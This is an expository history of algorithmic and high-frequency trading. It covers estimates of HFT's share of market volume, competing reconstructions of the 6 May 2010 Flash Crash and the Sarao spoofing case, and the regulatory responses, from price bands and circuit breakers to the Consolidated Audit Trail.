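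Haynes and Roberts counted each side of a trade separately and found that automation rose in every major group of futures between 2014–16 and 2016–18. It grew fastest in metals, from 54.1 to 67.6 percent, and in energy, from 57.5 to 66.5 percent, where people had been doing more of the trading. Agriculture reached 55.5 percent and currencies 84.4 percent. However, the automated share fell from 77.1 to 74.0 percent in one stock-index future, the E-mini Nasdaq 100. In another, the E-mini S&P 500, programs did 77 percent of ordinary trading but only 32 percent of "spread" trading, in which a trader buys one contract and sells a related one.

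Another CFTC study, described in Gizmodo's *The Vast Majority of All Futures Trading Is Now Automated*, looked at eight CME markets and found that automation was at least 70 percent in all of them except livestock. This is hard to reconcile with Haynes and Roberts, who put grains and oilseeds at 55 percent. One possible reason is that Haynes and Roberts counted contracts and the other study counted trades, which would give more weight to programs that trade in small sizes.

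### Estimates for US shares

A common claim is that HFT made up "60 to 73 percent" of US share volume in 2009. No original study of that figure has come to light, and the range probably combines two consultancies' numbers. Lee (2009) put the share at more than 60 percent in *New World Order*, a February report for Aite Group. In July, Robert Iati of TABB Group published a figure of 73 percent, which the press repeated around the world.

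The bottom of the range was never meant as a lower bound, and TABB cut the top figure from 73 to 70 percent within months. Global Custodian's *New TABB Group Research On High-Frequency Trading*, which announced the change, acknowledged that "definitional ambiguities" and a lack of evidence left room to debate the exact share. A year later people were confusing the two firms' estimates. Skinner (2010), a finance blogger, complained that Wikipedia credited Aite with TABB's 73 percent.

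TABB's method also left plenty of room for error. *What Percentage of U.S. Equity Trades Are High Frequency Trades?* (2010), a blog post, quotes the firm's explanation. TABB started with trading data from 115 head traders at US institutions and extrapolated to the rest. It then estimated small investors' trading from public data, added exchange figures on market making, and discussed the results with several HFT firms. In October 2009 this method put HFT at 61 percent of share volume, counting buyers and sellers separately. TABB's research director described the task as sizing "an industry that will never reveal its true number".

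Easthope and a coauthor at Celent, another consultancy, got a much lower figure for the end of 2009. They made assumptions about how many hedge funds, trading firms and market makers had adopted strategies that depend on speed.

The best-known series comes from *The race to zero*, a speech by Haldane (2011), the Bank of England's executive director for financial stability. Haldane said HFT had grown from under a fifth of US volume in 2005 to between two-thirds and three-quarters by July 2011, but gave no source or method for either figure. The 2005 figure conflicts with TABB's, which Mackenzie (2009) reported in the *Financial Times* article *High-frequency trading under scrutiny*. The 2011 figure is well above TABB's estimate for 2010, which appears in a newsletter from the consultancy Brattle (2011) alongside a claim of "over 70 percent".

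For 2025 there is an estimate from O’Connor (2025), in *How U.S Liquidity is Being Redefined*, written by the head of Americas market structure at the broker Liquidnet. The main figures are:

| Date | HFT's share of US share volume | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 2005 | Under 20% | Haldane |
| 2005 | 30% | TABB, in Mackenzie |
| February 2009 | More than 60% | Lee |
| July 2009 | Up to 73% | TABB, in Mackenzie |
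| End of 2009 | 42% | Easthope |
| 2010 | 56%, by value | TABB, in Brattle |
| July 2011 | Two-thirds to three-quarters | Haldane |
| 2016 | About 55% | Congressional Research Service |
| 2025 | About 45%, including other non-bank market makers | O’Connor |

The estimates for 2009 differ by 31 percentage points, so we shouldn't read the table as one continuous series. The best evidence that HFT's share later fell comes from TABB's estimates, which dropped from 61 percent of shares traded in 2009 to 51 percent a few years later. The decline looks about twice as large if measured from the abandoned 73 percent estimate. WatersTechnology's *The Industry Needs to Come Together on Policing Itself* notes that one newspaper printed the 51 percent figure on a Monday and another printed 70 percent the next day.

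### Europe

Bouveret and colleagues' results for May 2013 show how much the method matters when the trades stay the same:

| How they identified HFT | Share of value traded | Share of trades | Share of orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled firms | 24% | 30% | 58% |
| Order lifetimes | 43% | 49% | 76% |

HFT firms trade in small sizes and cancel many orders, so their share is lowest by value and highest by number of orders. Most of the gap between the two methods comes from investment banks, which accounted for 22 of the 43 percentage points by value under the lifetime method. Changing that method's cutoff from 100 milliseconds to 50 would have lowered HFT's share of value to 37 percent, and changing it to 500 would have raised it to 60 percent.

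The researchers presented 24 and 43 percent as lower and upper bounds, but the firm labels did not give the lower figure on every exchange. In Milan, labelled firms had 25 percent of the value traded, and the lifetime method found only 20 percent. On the Spanish exchange, the firm labels gave zero because no HFT firm was a direct member, and the lifetime method gave 32 percent.

Earlier, TABB had put HFT's share in Europe at 38 percent by value for 2010, and Haldane had put it at "over 35%" for 2011. The Congressional Research Service gave about 40 percent in 2016. All three figures are closer to ESMA's upper figure than to its lower one, which would make sense if they included banks. Writers have kept citing the 2013 results as if they were current. WatersTechnology's *Four years of academic study on HFT yields complicated results*, for example, says HFT "now represents" 24 to 43 percent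 of European volume.

### Figures for 2025 and 2026

O'Connor's 45 percent is probably the best recent figure for US shares, but it comes from Liquidnet's own analysis, without a published method. It covers HFT firms and other market makers that aren't banks, so it leaves out banks' fast trading and the execution algorithms of ordinary investors.

These firms account for a smaller share of trading than in 2009, but they don't necessarily trade less. O'Connor reports average volume of 17.1 billion shares a day through August 2025, 47 percent more than in 2024. At 45 percent of volume, these firms would trade about 7.7 billion shares a day. Small investors accounted for 21 percent of volume in 2025, compared with about 10 percent historically, according to Bloomberg Intelligence figures in SIFMA's *Equities and Options Monthly Metrics February 2026* (2026). Their orders often trade against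 a market maker's program, so trading by both groups can grow at the same time.

The machine share also depends on which trades the total includes. Cboe's *2025 U.S. Equities Year in Review* (2026) reports that 50.6 percent of volume traded off the exchanges in 2025, the first year in which more than half did. A machine share measured only on exchanges would leave out that volume.

The share of trading done by all algorithms must be higher than 45 percent, but there is no comparably recent figure for it. The finance professor Gbenga Ibikunle writes in International Banker's *Could High-Frequency Trading Slow Down the Real Economy?* (2026) that even traditional buy-and-hold investors now use execution algorithms. On the widest definition, the share has been close to 100 percent for years. Tabb wrote in *Written Testimony to the United States Senate* (2012) that "virtually all equity trading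 in the US is automated". That definition counts the routing and matching of orders, so it includes a small investor's order for 100 shares even if a person made every choice about it.

Message counts are more recent but don't help much in estimating machines' share of trading. Basar (2026), in *U.S. Exchanges Handle Record Volumes*, reported in November that the NYSE had processed more than a trillion messages in a day for the third time. People could not have typed them all, but a program that changes its price a thousand times and trades once adds far more to the message count than to trading volume.

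### When people noticed

By the time of the Flash Crash, HFT's dominance had been public knowledge for about a year. Lee's report of February 2009, the earliest estimate in the table, described HFT firms as having been "flying under the radar until recently". By July, Mackenzie was reporting that the SEC was looking into HFT. At a public U.S. Senate hearing that October (*Dark Pools, Flash Orders, High-Frequency Trading, and Other Market Structure Issues*, 2009), TABB's research director testified that high-frequency traders now did the job of specialists and market makers (Sussman, 2009). Of the institutional investors TABB had interviewed, 83 percent thought HFT's effect was positive or neutral. In March 2010 the Chicago Fed's *Controlling risk in a lightning-speed trading environment* (2010) repeated an estimate of 70 percent.

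Whether people noticed too late depends on which estimate is right. If HFT grew steadily from TABB's 30 percent in 2005 to 73 percent in July 2009, it passed half of US volume in about 2007. If it grew from Haldane's figure of under a fifth to Lee's 60 percent, it passed half in early 2008 or later. In either case, the first estimate came a year or two after HFT had become the majority. But if Easthope's 42 percent is right, HFT was still below half at the end of 2009, and consultants, senators and the SEC were all discussing it before it reached half. Algorithms of all kinds would have passed half earlier, since HFT is only part of the total.

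People in the business had noticed automation well before 2009. The SEC's majority predicted more of it in 2005, and institutional traders were choosing execution algorithms for their own orders. But they had no reliable idea of how much trading HFT firms did, partly because those firms kept their activities secret. In that sense, the change went unmeasured while it was happening. These figures don't show whether the wider public had noticed it.

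Regulators published their own counts later still. ESMA published its study in 2014, and CFTC staff published their first in March 2015, with data starting in November 2012. Before the CFTC staff's study appeared, the CFTC's *Concept Release on Risk Controls and System Safeguards for Automated Trading Environments* had described a "fundamental transition from human-centered trading venues" to automated ones.

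It is easier to date when algorithms passed half of trading if an exchange publishes the numbers, as in India. According to Business Standard's *Trading with machine* (2025), people did most of the share trading by value on the National Stock Exchange until 2023–24, and algorithms had about 54 percent by the end of February 2025. Estimates for US shares don't agree closely enough to identify the year.

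## Reconstructions of the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010

The afternoon of 6 May 2010 is much better documented than HFT's share of trading. The fall began in the E-mini S&P 500, an index future traded electronically on CME in Chicago. CME's records list every E-mini trade and the accounts on both sides, so investigators can follow the crash almost second by second. They still disagree about what caused it.

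The staffs of the CFTC and the SEC investigated together and published preliminary findings twelve days after the crash, according to a statement by the two agencies' chairs (CFTC, 2010). Their final report explaining about half an hour of trading came out on 30 September, almost five months after the crash (CFTC, *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* page).

The staff's account of the futures market drew partly on an early version of *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, published in final form in 2017. All four authors had worked for the CFTC as employees or contractors. Where the staff report and the paper agree, they are not two independent findings.

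In slides about their study, Kirilenko and colleagues cite a survey from June 2010, before the final report, in which more than 80 percent of US advisers to small investors mainly blamed the crash on overreliance on computers and HFT.

### The fall in the futures market

Bart Chilton, a CFTC commissioner, described the markets as "skittish all day", largely because of worsening economic news from Europe. Chilton (2010) wrote in *Crash Cart* that sellers were struggling to find buyers by mid-afternoon.

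At 2:32 p.m. New York time, a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. It wanted to hedge shares it owned, so that if prices fell, a gain on the futures would offset the loss. The staff did not name the company, but a source told the Associated Press that it was Waddell & Reed, a Kansas firm, according to PLANSPONSOR's *Regulators Release Flash Crash Probe Report* (2010). No other trader had changed its E-mini position by so much in one day that year.

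People at the company decided to sell, chose an execution algorithm and set it to sell 9 percent of the volume traded in the previous minute, without regard to price or time. The staff found that the company had sold on this scale before, using a combination of manual trading and algorithms that took account of price and time as well as volume. Selling the first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours on that occasion and about 20 minutes on 6 May.

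HFT firms bought many of the first contracts, along with slower market makers and long-term investors. Arbitrageurs, who profit when two prices that should match differ, also bought the falling E-mini. At the same time, they sold either SPY, an exchange-traded fund (ETF) that holds shares in the same 500 companies, or the companies' shares themselves. Their trades spread the selling from Chicago to the stock market.

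The HFT firms soon began to sell the contracts they had bought. Few other traders wanted them, so the firms bought and resold contracts among themselves, which the staff compared to passing a hot potato. In the 14 seconds after 2:45:13, the firms traded more than 27,000 contracts, about 49 percent of all volume, but their combined holdings rose by only about 200 contracts.

By 2:45:28 the program had sold about 35,000 contracts. Buy orders for fewer than 1,050 contracts remained in the order book, less than 1 percent of the number at the start of the day. The price had fallen nearly 5 percent in three and a half minutes, according to *The Flash Crash* (Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin, 2016), a working paper that uses records of orders as well as trades.

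At that moment an automatic safeguard at CME stopped trading for five seconds. The safeguard detects chains of stop orders, which turn into orders to buy or sell once the price reaches a set level. If such a chain would move the E-mini by more than six index points, roughly half a percent, the matching engine pauses trading. Traders can still send and cancel orders, but nothing trades until an auction sets a new price. The E-mini reopened at 2:45:33 and soon began to rise. By 2:55 it had returned to its level just before the plunge.

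### Why the selling program sped up

On the three previous days, an average of about 5,900 E-mini contracts had traded per minute. At nine percent of that volume, or about 530 contracts a minute, the program would have needed about two hours and 20 minutes to sell 75,000 contracts. It sold about 2,600 a minute between 2:32 and the pause on 6 May.

A small invented example shows how trading among machines can have this effect. Suppose other investors trade 10,000 contracts a minute regardless of what the program does. The program's own sales also count as volume, and the traders who buy from it resell each contract *h* times among themselves within the same minute. The program then sells

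next minute's sales = 0.09 × [10,000 + (1 + *h*) × this minute's sales]

If the program starts after a minute with 10,000 contracts of volume, it sells these numbers of contracts:

| Minute | No resales | 5 resales per contract | 11 resales per contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 900 | 900 | 900 |
| 2 | 981 | 1,386 | 1,872 |
| 3 | 988 | 1,648 | 2,922 |
| 4 | 989 | 1,790 | 4,056 |
| 5 | 989 | 1,867 | 5,280 |
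| Later | 989 | Levels off near 1,957 | Keeps growing |

All three columns have the same number of investors who want to own the contracts. They differ only in how often traders resell the contracts, and the formula counts each resale as a purchase by a new investor. With more than about ten resales per contract, the program's sales never level off. A limit on price or a minimum time for the whole order would have broken this loop.

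The example exaggerates the role of HFT firms on 6 May. Total E-mini volume more than doubled compared with the previous three days, but HFT firms' share of it fell from 34 to 29 percent, so other traders must have traded more too. Resales among HFT firms can account for only part of the program's acceleration.

The program's selling also can't explain the whole price movement. When trading resumed after the pause, the program still had about 40,000 contracts to sell, more than it had sold during the fall. Buyers had come back by then, so the price rose over the next several minutes even as the program sold the rest.

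### Shares at a cent and at $100,000

The worst prices in individual shares came after the E-mini had begun to recover. Accenture, a consulting company, fell from $39.98 at 2:46 to one cent at 2:49, and was back at $39.51 by 2:50. Apple's shares briefly traded at almost $100,000 each.

The staff traced this second stage to the disappearance of market makers. Many firms had set their programs to pause when prices moved too far, so that people could check whether the data were right and how much money the firm might lose. After these checks, some firms resumed with wider spreads or smaller orders, and a significant number stopped trading. Some dealers who usually filled small investors' orders themselves began sending them to the exchanges, where few buyers were left. A few firms began handling orders by hand but couldn't keep up with the volume.

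Meanwhile, sell orders kept arriving, many of them from small investors who had left stop-loss orders, which are instructions to sell if a share falls to a chosen price. Once triggered, a stop-loss order usually becomes a market order.

The best price left was often a stub quote, a price at which the market maker who posted it never expected to trade. Some market makers had a formal duty to post both a bid and an offer at all times, and they could meet it with a bid of one cent and an offer of $100,000. In the small order book from the beginning of this history, a market order to sell would normally get $20.00. If the buyers at $20.00, $19.99 and $19.97 all cancel, leaving only the stub quote, the same order gets one cent.

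Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 shares and funds took place at prices at least 60 percent above or below their 2:40 level. After the market closed, the exchanges and the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the successor to the NASD, agreed to cancel these trades as clearly erroneous. ETFs accounted for a disproportionate share of the cancelled trades.

Because of the 60 percent cutoff, the exchanges treated similar losses very differently. If a share had stood at $40 at 2:40, they would cancel a sale at $16 but not one at $17. An investor whose stop-loss order sold 100 shares at $17 lost $2,300 compared with the earlier price, while somebody who sold at one cent got the shares back. Traders didn't know during the crash where the cutoff would be. If a firm bought shares cheaply and resold them, and the exchanges then cancelled only the purchase, it would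 owe shares it didn't have. Some firms gave this risk as a reason for withdrawing.

By 3:08 most shares were again trading close to their earlier prices.

### How HFT firms' holdings changed

Kirilenko and colleagues studied how HFT firms had behaved. They used every E-mini trade from 3 to 6 May made during stock market hours or in the first 15 minutes after the close. These trades involved more than 15,000 accounts. The accounts carry no official labels such as "market maker", so the researchers sorted them by how they traded.

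They first looked for intermediaries, accounts that bought and sold throughout the day without building up a large position. An account qualified if it met three conditions on 3 to 5 May:

- It traded at least 10 contracts on one of the days.
- Its net position at the end of the day averaged no more than 5 percent of the contracts it had traded.
- Its holdings during the day typically stayed within 0.5 percent of its trading volume from that closing position.

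The researchers called the 16 busiest of these accounts High Frequency Traders and the others Market Makers. They chose both groups using only the days before the crash. If they had included 6 May, they would have excluded any firm that built up an unusually large position in the crash, and the remaining firms would have looked steadier than they were.

The 16 HFT accounts never held more than about 4,000 contracts combined on any of the four days, and the Market Makers stayed within 1,500. Both groups bought as the price fell on 6 May, but the selling program alone was set to sell 75,000 contracts.

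Between 2:32 and the pause, long-term investors sold 33,944 more contracts than other long-term investors bought. This is close to the 35,000 that the program sold in the same period, which is good evidence for the staff's emphasis on that one order. Subtracting the program's sales would leave long-term buying and selling almost balanced, but the rest of the market was reacting to the program and might have behaved differently without it.

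To find out whether intermediaries changed their behavior when prices fell, Kirilenko and colleagues estimated this equation for each second *t*:

Δ*y*ₜ = α + φΔ*y*ₜ₋₁ + δ*y*ₜ₋₁ + β₀Δ*p*ₜ + β₁Δ*p*ₜ₋₁ + … + β₂₀Δ*p*ₜ₋₂₀ + εₜ

Here *y* is a group's holdings, Δ*y* is the change in them, and Δ*p* is the change in price. The coefficient δ shows how quickly the group returns toward holding nothing. The β coefficients show whether it tends to buy or sell when the price moves, in the same second and over the next 20 seconds. The last term, εₜ, is whatever the equation doesn't explain. The researchers then let all the coefficients take different values during the fall and the recovery.

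Only one of the HFT accounts' price coefficients changed significantly during the fall, and the changes were not significant when tested together. The same test showed a clear change for the Market Makers. However, the fall lasted only 808 seconds, so the tests could have missed a small change in the HFT firms' behavior.

The HFT accounts' ordinary behavior could still do damage. A program that never holds many contracts must sell soon after it buys, even when there are almost no buyers left. Shortly before the pause, the HFT accounts sold about 2,000 contracts they had bought earlier, using orders that traded immediately, and the price fell significantly further. The Market Makers kept the contracts they had bought until after the pause.

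The study also found that, in normal conditions, HFT firms did not trade like traditional market makers. A market maker usually buys from impatient sellers as the price falls, but the HFT accounts tended to buy during seconds when the price rose and sell during seconds when it fell. Just before the best offer went up, they made 57.7 percent of the immediate purchases at the old price, compared with 34 percent at other times. Just after it rose, they made only 14.8 percent of immediate purchases and supplied more of the contracts on offer. They were quick to trade at prices that were about to go out of date, as the "bandits" had done with Nasdaq's dealers in the 1980s and 1990s. Their trading on 6 May followed broadly the same pattern.

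In a draft of the study, Kirilenko, Samadi and colleagues (2011) concluded that HFT firms "did not trigger the Flash Crash" but worsened it by how they responded to the selling. In the published version, they state their main result more cautiously, saying that the firms' trading pattern did not change when prices fell. The 2011 conclusion still seems right for the E-mini, since the HFT accounts had no large position of their own to sell.

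Paul Zubulake, an analyst at Aite Group, went further and took the staff report to mean that high-frequency traders "were not responsible", according to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*. This reading is hard to reconcile with the 2,000 contracts these traders sold just before the pause, or with the share-trading firms whose withdrawal left customers selling shares at a cent.

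People also limit how much they will buy in a crash, as the NYSE's specialists did in 1962. But intermediaries in the E-mini, unlike the specialists, had no duty to keep the market orderly.

### Nanex, toxic orders and fragmented markets

Nanex, a company that sells market data, argued that the large seller never used marketable orders, which are priced to trade at once with a waiting buyer. If so, the program only posted offers and waited for buyers to accept them. Other traders must then have used up the buyers' orders and pushed the price down, and the staff would have had to look harder at who those traders were.

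Albert Menkveld and Bart Yueshen obtained Waddell & Reed's records of the sale and found that half of its sell orders were market orders. This contradicts Nanex's claim, but part of the argument still holds, because the other half were limit orders, some of which may have waited for buyers. A program that waits still adds to the supply of contracts, but it depletes the order book less than one that sells to every available buyer.

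The economists David Easley, Marcos López de Prado and Maureen O'Hara studied the hours before the crash. They call order flow toxic when market makers are likely to be trading with better-informed traders. To measure toxicity, they divide trading into blocks of equal volume and compare buying with selling in each. If sellers initiated 600 of a block's 1,000 contracts and buyers initiated 400, the imbalance is 200 / 1,000, or 20 percent. With 900 and 100, it is 80 percent. The measure is the average imbalance over recent blocks. When it is high, market makers have reason to trade less or leave the market.

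The three economists found abnormally high toxicity for hours before the crash. This fits the evidence that buyers' orders were already getting scarce, and it suggests that market makers who left had a sensible reason. But hours of high toxicity can't explain why the price collapsed at 2:42. The measure also can't distinguish sellers who knew something from those who were frightened by the news from Europe.

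In *The Flash Crash: A Cautionary Tale About Highly Fragmented Markets*, Menkveld and Yueshen blame a breakdown of arbitrage. Investors trade the same shares, and close substitutes such as the E-mini and SPY, in many separate places. Arbitrageurs normally connect these markets, so someone selling E-minis in Chicago can indirectly reach people who want to buy shares in New York. If arbitrageurs stop, the seller can reach only the buyers on one platform, and the same order moves the price much further.

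In an article for INSEAD Knowledge, a business school's magazine, Menkveld and Yueshen report that share prices on different venues stopped matching just before the crash. The stocks in which this happened first were also the first to crash. The researchers call their evidence "suggestive", which seems fair. We would expect this order of events if broken arbitrage caused the crash, but another problem, such as slow data or frightened market makers, could have disrupted arbitrage first and prices a moment later.

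Their account also seems to conflict with Kirilenko and colleagues' finding about who bought from the long-term sellers. Most of the 33,944 contracts went to accounts that the researchers call Opportunistic Traders, many of which they think were arbitrageurs selling shares at the same time. So arbitrage seems to have worked for at least part of the period after 2:32. Both findings can be right if it worked during the first minutes and failed near the end, when the price fell fastest.

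### The case against Navinder Sarao

Commenting on the staff report, Zubulake had also said that "there was no market manipulation". In 2015 the CFTC and the US Department of Justice accused Navinder Sarao, who traded E-minis for his own account from London, of manipulating prices and contributing to the crash.

They alleged that he had used spoofing, which means placing orders that one intends to cancel before they trade. Suppose the best offer in the E-mini is 1,150 points. A spoofer places large sell orders at slightly higher prices, where they are unlikely to trade. Other traders expect heavy selling and lower their own prices. The spoofer buys at the lower price, cancels the sell orders and sells when the price recovers. Experts for the government argued that a large imbalance between buy and sell orders, several steps away from the best price, had a significant effect on later prices.

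Aldrich and colleagues tested this argument with the full E-mini order book, which in CME's data covers the ten best prices on each side. They confirmed that sell orders had greatly outnumbered buy orders in the hour before the crash, but only at prices some distance from the best offer, as Sarao's alleged spoofing would have produced. They then examined a variety of days and found that imbalances at those distances predicted price changes weakly or not at all. Where the effect was statistically detectable, it was tiny over the periods that mattered.

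They concluded that the crash would probably have happened without Sarao, and that nobody, including him, could have foreseen that his orders would cause it. They preferred the staff's explanation, a very large sale in an already unsettled market, and built a simulation in which this combination produces a crash.

They acknowledge that their test measures the average effect of distant orders over many days, and that the effect might have been larger on one unusual day. Some programs may have been monitoring for this kind of imbalance, and their reaction may have helped drive slower traders out of the market. Nobody can rule this out without knowing how those programs worked.

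Aldrich and colleagues add that if the government was right about Sarao's influence, the market was alarmingly fragile, because a small trader could help to bring it down. That would be more worrying than if it took a $4.1 billion sale to start a crash.

Sarao pleaded guilty in November 2016 to one count of spoofing and one of wire fraud. In January 2020 a judge in Chicago sentenced him to time served and a year of home confinement. His plea established that he broke the law but not how much he contributed to the crash, since a prosecutor can prove spoofing without showing that it moved the whole market.

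### Where the accounts agree, and what order data can't settle

The main accounts agree that no news about companies or the economy can explain a fall and recovery of that size within half an hour, and that buyers had been getting scarce before the fall and nearly vanished from the E-mini during it. Chilton's comment on the staff report, that there was "no one culprit", fits most of them. None depends on a program malfunctioning. The selling program followed its instructions, HFT firms kept to their usual limits, and many of the programs that stopped trading did so on human instructions.

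The accounts differ mainly on which of these conditions mattered most. The staff emphasized the large sale, Easley and his coauthors the earlier one-sided trading, and Menkveld and Yueshen the broken links between venues. These explanations are largely compatible, since a large sale does more harm when market makers have left and arbitrage has stopped. The accounts conflict more sharply over whether the seller pushed the price down or mostly waited for buyers, and whether Sarao's orders made any difference.

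A stressed, busy market was not enough to cause a crash. Aldrich and colleagues compared 6 May with 9 August 2011, which had the most message traffic CME had recorded by the time of their study. Conditions were similarly tense, and the E-mini followed a similar path between 2:15 and 3:15 on both days, except that it did not suddenly plunge and rebound in 2011.

Better data can't fully resolve the remaining disagreements. Kirilenko and colleagues could see who made each trade but not the orders that never traded, so they couldn't see buyers cancel. Aldrich and colleagues could see the orders but not who placed them. Even a record with both would show the millisecond at which a bid disappeared but not the reason, which might be a rule in a program, delayed price data or a person pressing a button. Trading firms also keep their programs secret. And nobody can rerun the afternoon without the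 large sale, or without Sarao, to see whether the market would still have crashed.

The end of the crash is as hard to explain as the beginning. The staff credited the five-second pause, because prices steadied as soon as trading resumed. But Aldrich and colleagues found another change at almost the same time. When the crash began, some SPY trades had started to reach the public record late, so traders who relied on it saw old prices mixed with new ones. The delays grew to 90 seconds, at which point the rules required the trades to be labelled as late. The recovery began immediately afterwards.

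Traders may have stopped buying because they didn't trust the data, and come back once they could tell which prices were old. Or the delays may only have been a symptom of very heavy trading. Aldrich and colleagues call their evidence preliminary, and they allow that the five-second pause in Chicago may have given the data time to catch up. The answer matters for the rules regulators adopted afterwards, because the pause became a leading example of a circuit breaker that worked.

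## Official responses to the Flash Crash, and the failures that followed

US regulators began changing the rules within weeks of the crash, while investigators were still working out its cause. More than a year later, Haldane said it was still unclear what had caused the crash or whether it could happen again. By then exchanges were pausing trading in individual shares, market makers could no longer post stub quotes, and the SEC had adopted a rule requiring brokers to check customers' orders automatically.

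Five days after the crash, the SEC and the CFTC set up the eight-member Joint CFTC-SEC Advisory Committee. It included three former heads of the two agencies and Maureen O'Hara, one of the economists who measured toxic order flow. In *Recommendations Regarding Regulation of Trading in Equity Securities* (2011), the committee wrote that competition between exchanges had essentially ended market makers' formal duties. It warned that an order book could empty and prices could crash even without an extraordinary event, because traders can cancel orders instantly. Many of its recommendations were meant to limit the damage when this happened.

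### Pauses and price bands

In June 2010, the exchanges introduced the first new safeguard, a circuit breaker for individual stocks. If a stock's price moved by 10 percent or more within five minutes, all venues stopped trading it for at least five minutes. The exchange that listed the stock then held an auction to find a new price. The rule applied from 9:45 a.m. to 3:35 p.m. and at first covered only companies in the S&P 500.

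The advisory committee supported these pauses but saw several problems. A pause began only after somebody had traded at a bad price, and one mistaken trade could trigger it. It also lasted five minutes even if buyers came back within seconds. The committee recommended first blocking trades outside a permitted range, and pausing only if the market didn't recover quickly.

The exchanges proposed such a system, called limit up-limit down, in April 2011. *SEC Approves SRO Proposals to Address Extraordinary Volatility in Individual Stocks*, a summary by the law firm Kelley Drye, described a one-year pilot due to start in February 2013. The pilot started in April 2013 and lasted six years, until the SEC made the system permanent.

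The system calculates a reference price for each share, normally the average price of its trades over the previous five minutes. It then sets a band around that price. The Federal Register (2024) gives these widths:

| Reference price | Large companies and actively traded funds | Other shares and funds |
|---|---|---|
| Above $3 | 5% | 10% |
| $0.75 to $3 | 20% | 20% |
| Below $0.75 | 15 cents or 75%, whichever is less | 15 cents or 75%, whichever is less |

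For a large company with a reference price of $40, the limits are 5% below and above that price, at $38 and $42. No venue may trade the share outside that range. If sellers cut their best offer to $38 and nobody will pay that much, the share enters a "limit state". Normal trading resumes if, within 15 seconds, buyers take all the offers at $38 or the sellers cancel them. Otherwise the listing exchange declares a five-minute pause on all venues, according to the *Notice of Filing and Immediate Effectiveness of the Second Amendment*.

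Under this rule, Accenture's shares could not have fallen to one cent within minutes. But the bands move with the share's five-minute average price. If a share falls steadily and its trades are evenly spaced, that average is roughly its price two and a half minutes earlier, so the share reaches a 5 percent band only if it falls faster than about 2 percent a minute. A share falling slightly slower than that could lose about 18 percent in ten minutes without a pause.

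Before CME paused trading, the E-mini fell more slowly than that. Price bands on shares would therefore have prevented the most absurd trades of 6 May, but probably not the general fall before them.

A separate circuit breaker covers the whole market. In 2010 it was based on the Dow Jones index, and a 10 percent fall did not stop trading if it came after 2:30 p.m. The crash began at 2:32. The committee suggested using the S&P 500 instead, with shorter halts that could start later in the day. The SEC approved a new version in 2012, under which a 7 percent fall in the S&P 500 before 3:25 p.m. stops trading for 15 minutes. A 13 percent fall stops it again, and a 20 percent fall ends the day's trading. The S&P 500 was down more than 8 percent at its lowest point on 6 May, enough to have triggered the new breaker.

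### Stub quotes and cancelled trades

Since December 2010, market makers with a formal duty to quote have had to keep their bids and offers within a set distance of the best price. The distance was 8 percent for shares that the first circuit breakers covered. If the best bid was $40, a market maker's bid had to be at least $36.80, so a bid of one cent no longer met the duty.

The lowest bid this rule allows also moves with the market. If the best bid dropped to $30, the market maker could lower its bid to $27.60. A market maker can meet the requirement by quoting as few as 100 shares, and the rule doesn't apply to HFT firms that haven't registered as market makers.

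The exchanges also set clearer rules in advance for cancelling trades. On 6 May they had chosen the 60 percent cutoff after the market closed. Under the new rules, if an event affected more than 20 stocks, they would cancel trades at least 30 percent away from the reference price. Traders who bought during a crash could now estimate which of their purchases would stand.

### Controls at brokers and exchanges

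The SEC proposed the Market Access Rule in January 2010, before the crash, and adopted it that November. Some brokers had been letting customers send orders to exchanges under the broker's name without any checks, a practice called naked access. The rule requires automatic checks before an order leaves the broker. For example, if a customer with a $50 million limit has already used $49.5 million, the broker's system must reject a $1 million order. It must also reject orders whose price or size suggests a mistake.

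The SEC adopted Regulation SCI (Systems Compliance and Integrity) in 2014, after several technical failures at exchanges and trading firms. It requires exchanges, clearing houses and large alternative trading systems to test their computers, maintain backups and report serious failures to the SEC. It doesn't cover trading firms' programs. In 2023 the SEC proposed extending the rule to the largest brokers, but it withdrew the proposal in 2025. SEC commissioner Roisman (2020) also urged the agency to consider extending the rule to electronic platforms for trading US government bonds.

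The Dodd-Frank Act of July 2010 explicitly banned spoofing in futures markets. According to the Congressional Research Service, the laws on shares contain no such explicit ban, so the SEC pursues spoofing there under broader rules against fraud and manipulation.

### The Consolidated Audit Trail

In 2010 the SEC had no single record of orders in US shares. For decades it had asked brokers for trading data on paper forms known as "blue sheets", which became electronic in the late 1980s. Nasdaq shares and options later got separate audit trails. Combining these records was slow and prone to error, according to the SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026).

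The SEC proposed a single database on 26 May 2010, twenty days after the crash. In 2012 it adopted Rule 613, which required the exchanges and FINRA to design and run the database, called the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT). The SEC approved their plan in 2016. In July 2024, more than 14 years after the crash, the exchanges and FINRA reported that the system was complete.

The CAT records orders, changes, cancellations and trades across all share and options venues, along with the firms that reported them. Researchers who studied the 2010 crash had no record that combined all of this. But the CAT doesn't cover futures, so if another crash began in the E-mini, investigators would still have to combine the SEC's data with CME's.

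Automated trading has also made the database expensive. The CAT took in 154 trillion records in 2024, compared with the roughly 14.6 trillion a year projected in the 2016 plan. SEC staff found that options quotes on a typical day rose from 8.8 billion in January 2017 to 243.8 billion in March 2025. The SEC had expected the system to cost about $55.8 million a year. The exchanges and FINRA first budgeted more than $248 million for 2025, and cost-cutting brought the 2026 budget down to about $156 million.

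Privacy was another source of conflict. Randall (2026), in *SEC proposes overhaul of Consolidated Audit Trail to cut costs*, reports that the American Securities Association, an industry group, called the database "a honeypot of sensitive investor information". The SEC phased out the collection of names, addresses and birth years, finishing in January 2026. To identify an investor, regulators must now use other sources, including the electronic blue sheets that the CAT was supposed to improve on.

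The parties also fought over who should pay. In March 2026, the SEC approved a new way of sharing the costs (*Order Approving an Amendment to the National Market System Plan*, 2026). Eight months later, it proposed replacing the whole arrangement.

The proposal of 20 November 2026 would rescind Rule 613 but keep the database. Under a new Rule 17a-26, exchanges and brokers would report substantially the same data directly to the SEC or an organization it chooses. The SEC would take over the system from 29 exchanges and associations, and Congress would fund it, according to Legis1's *SEC Proposes Taking Control of Trade Data* (2026). Randall puts the expected savings at more than $100 million a year. The SEC is taking comments until 25 January 2027.

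Direct control would make it clearer who is responsible for the database, and major exchanges and trading firms supported public funding. But the database's budget would then depend on Congress, which could cut it in a year when few people were worried about crashes.

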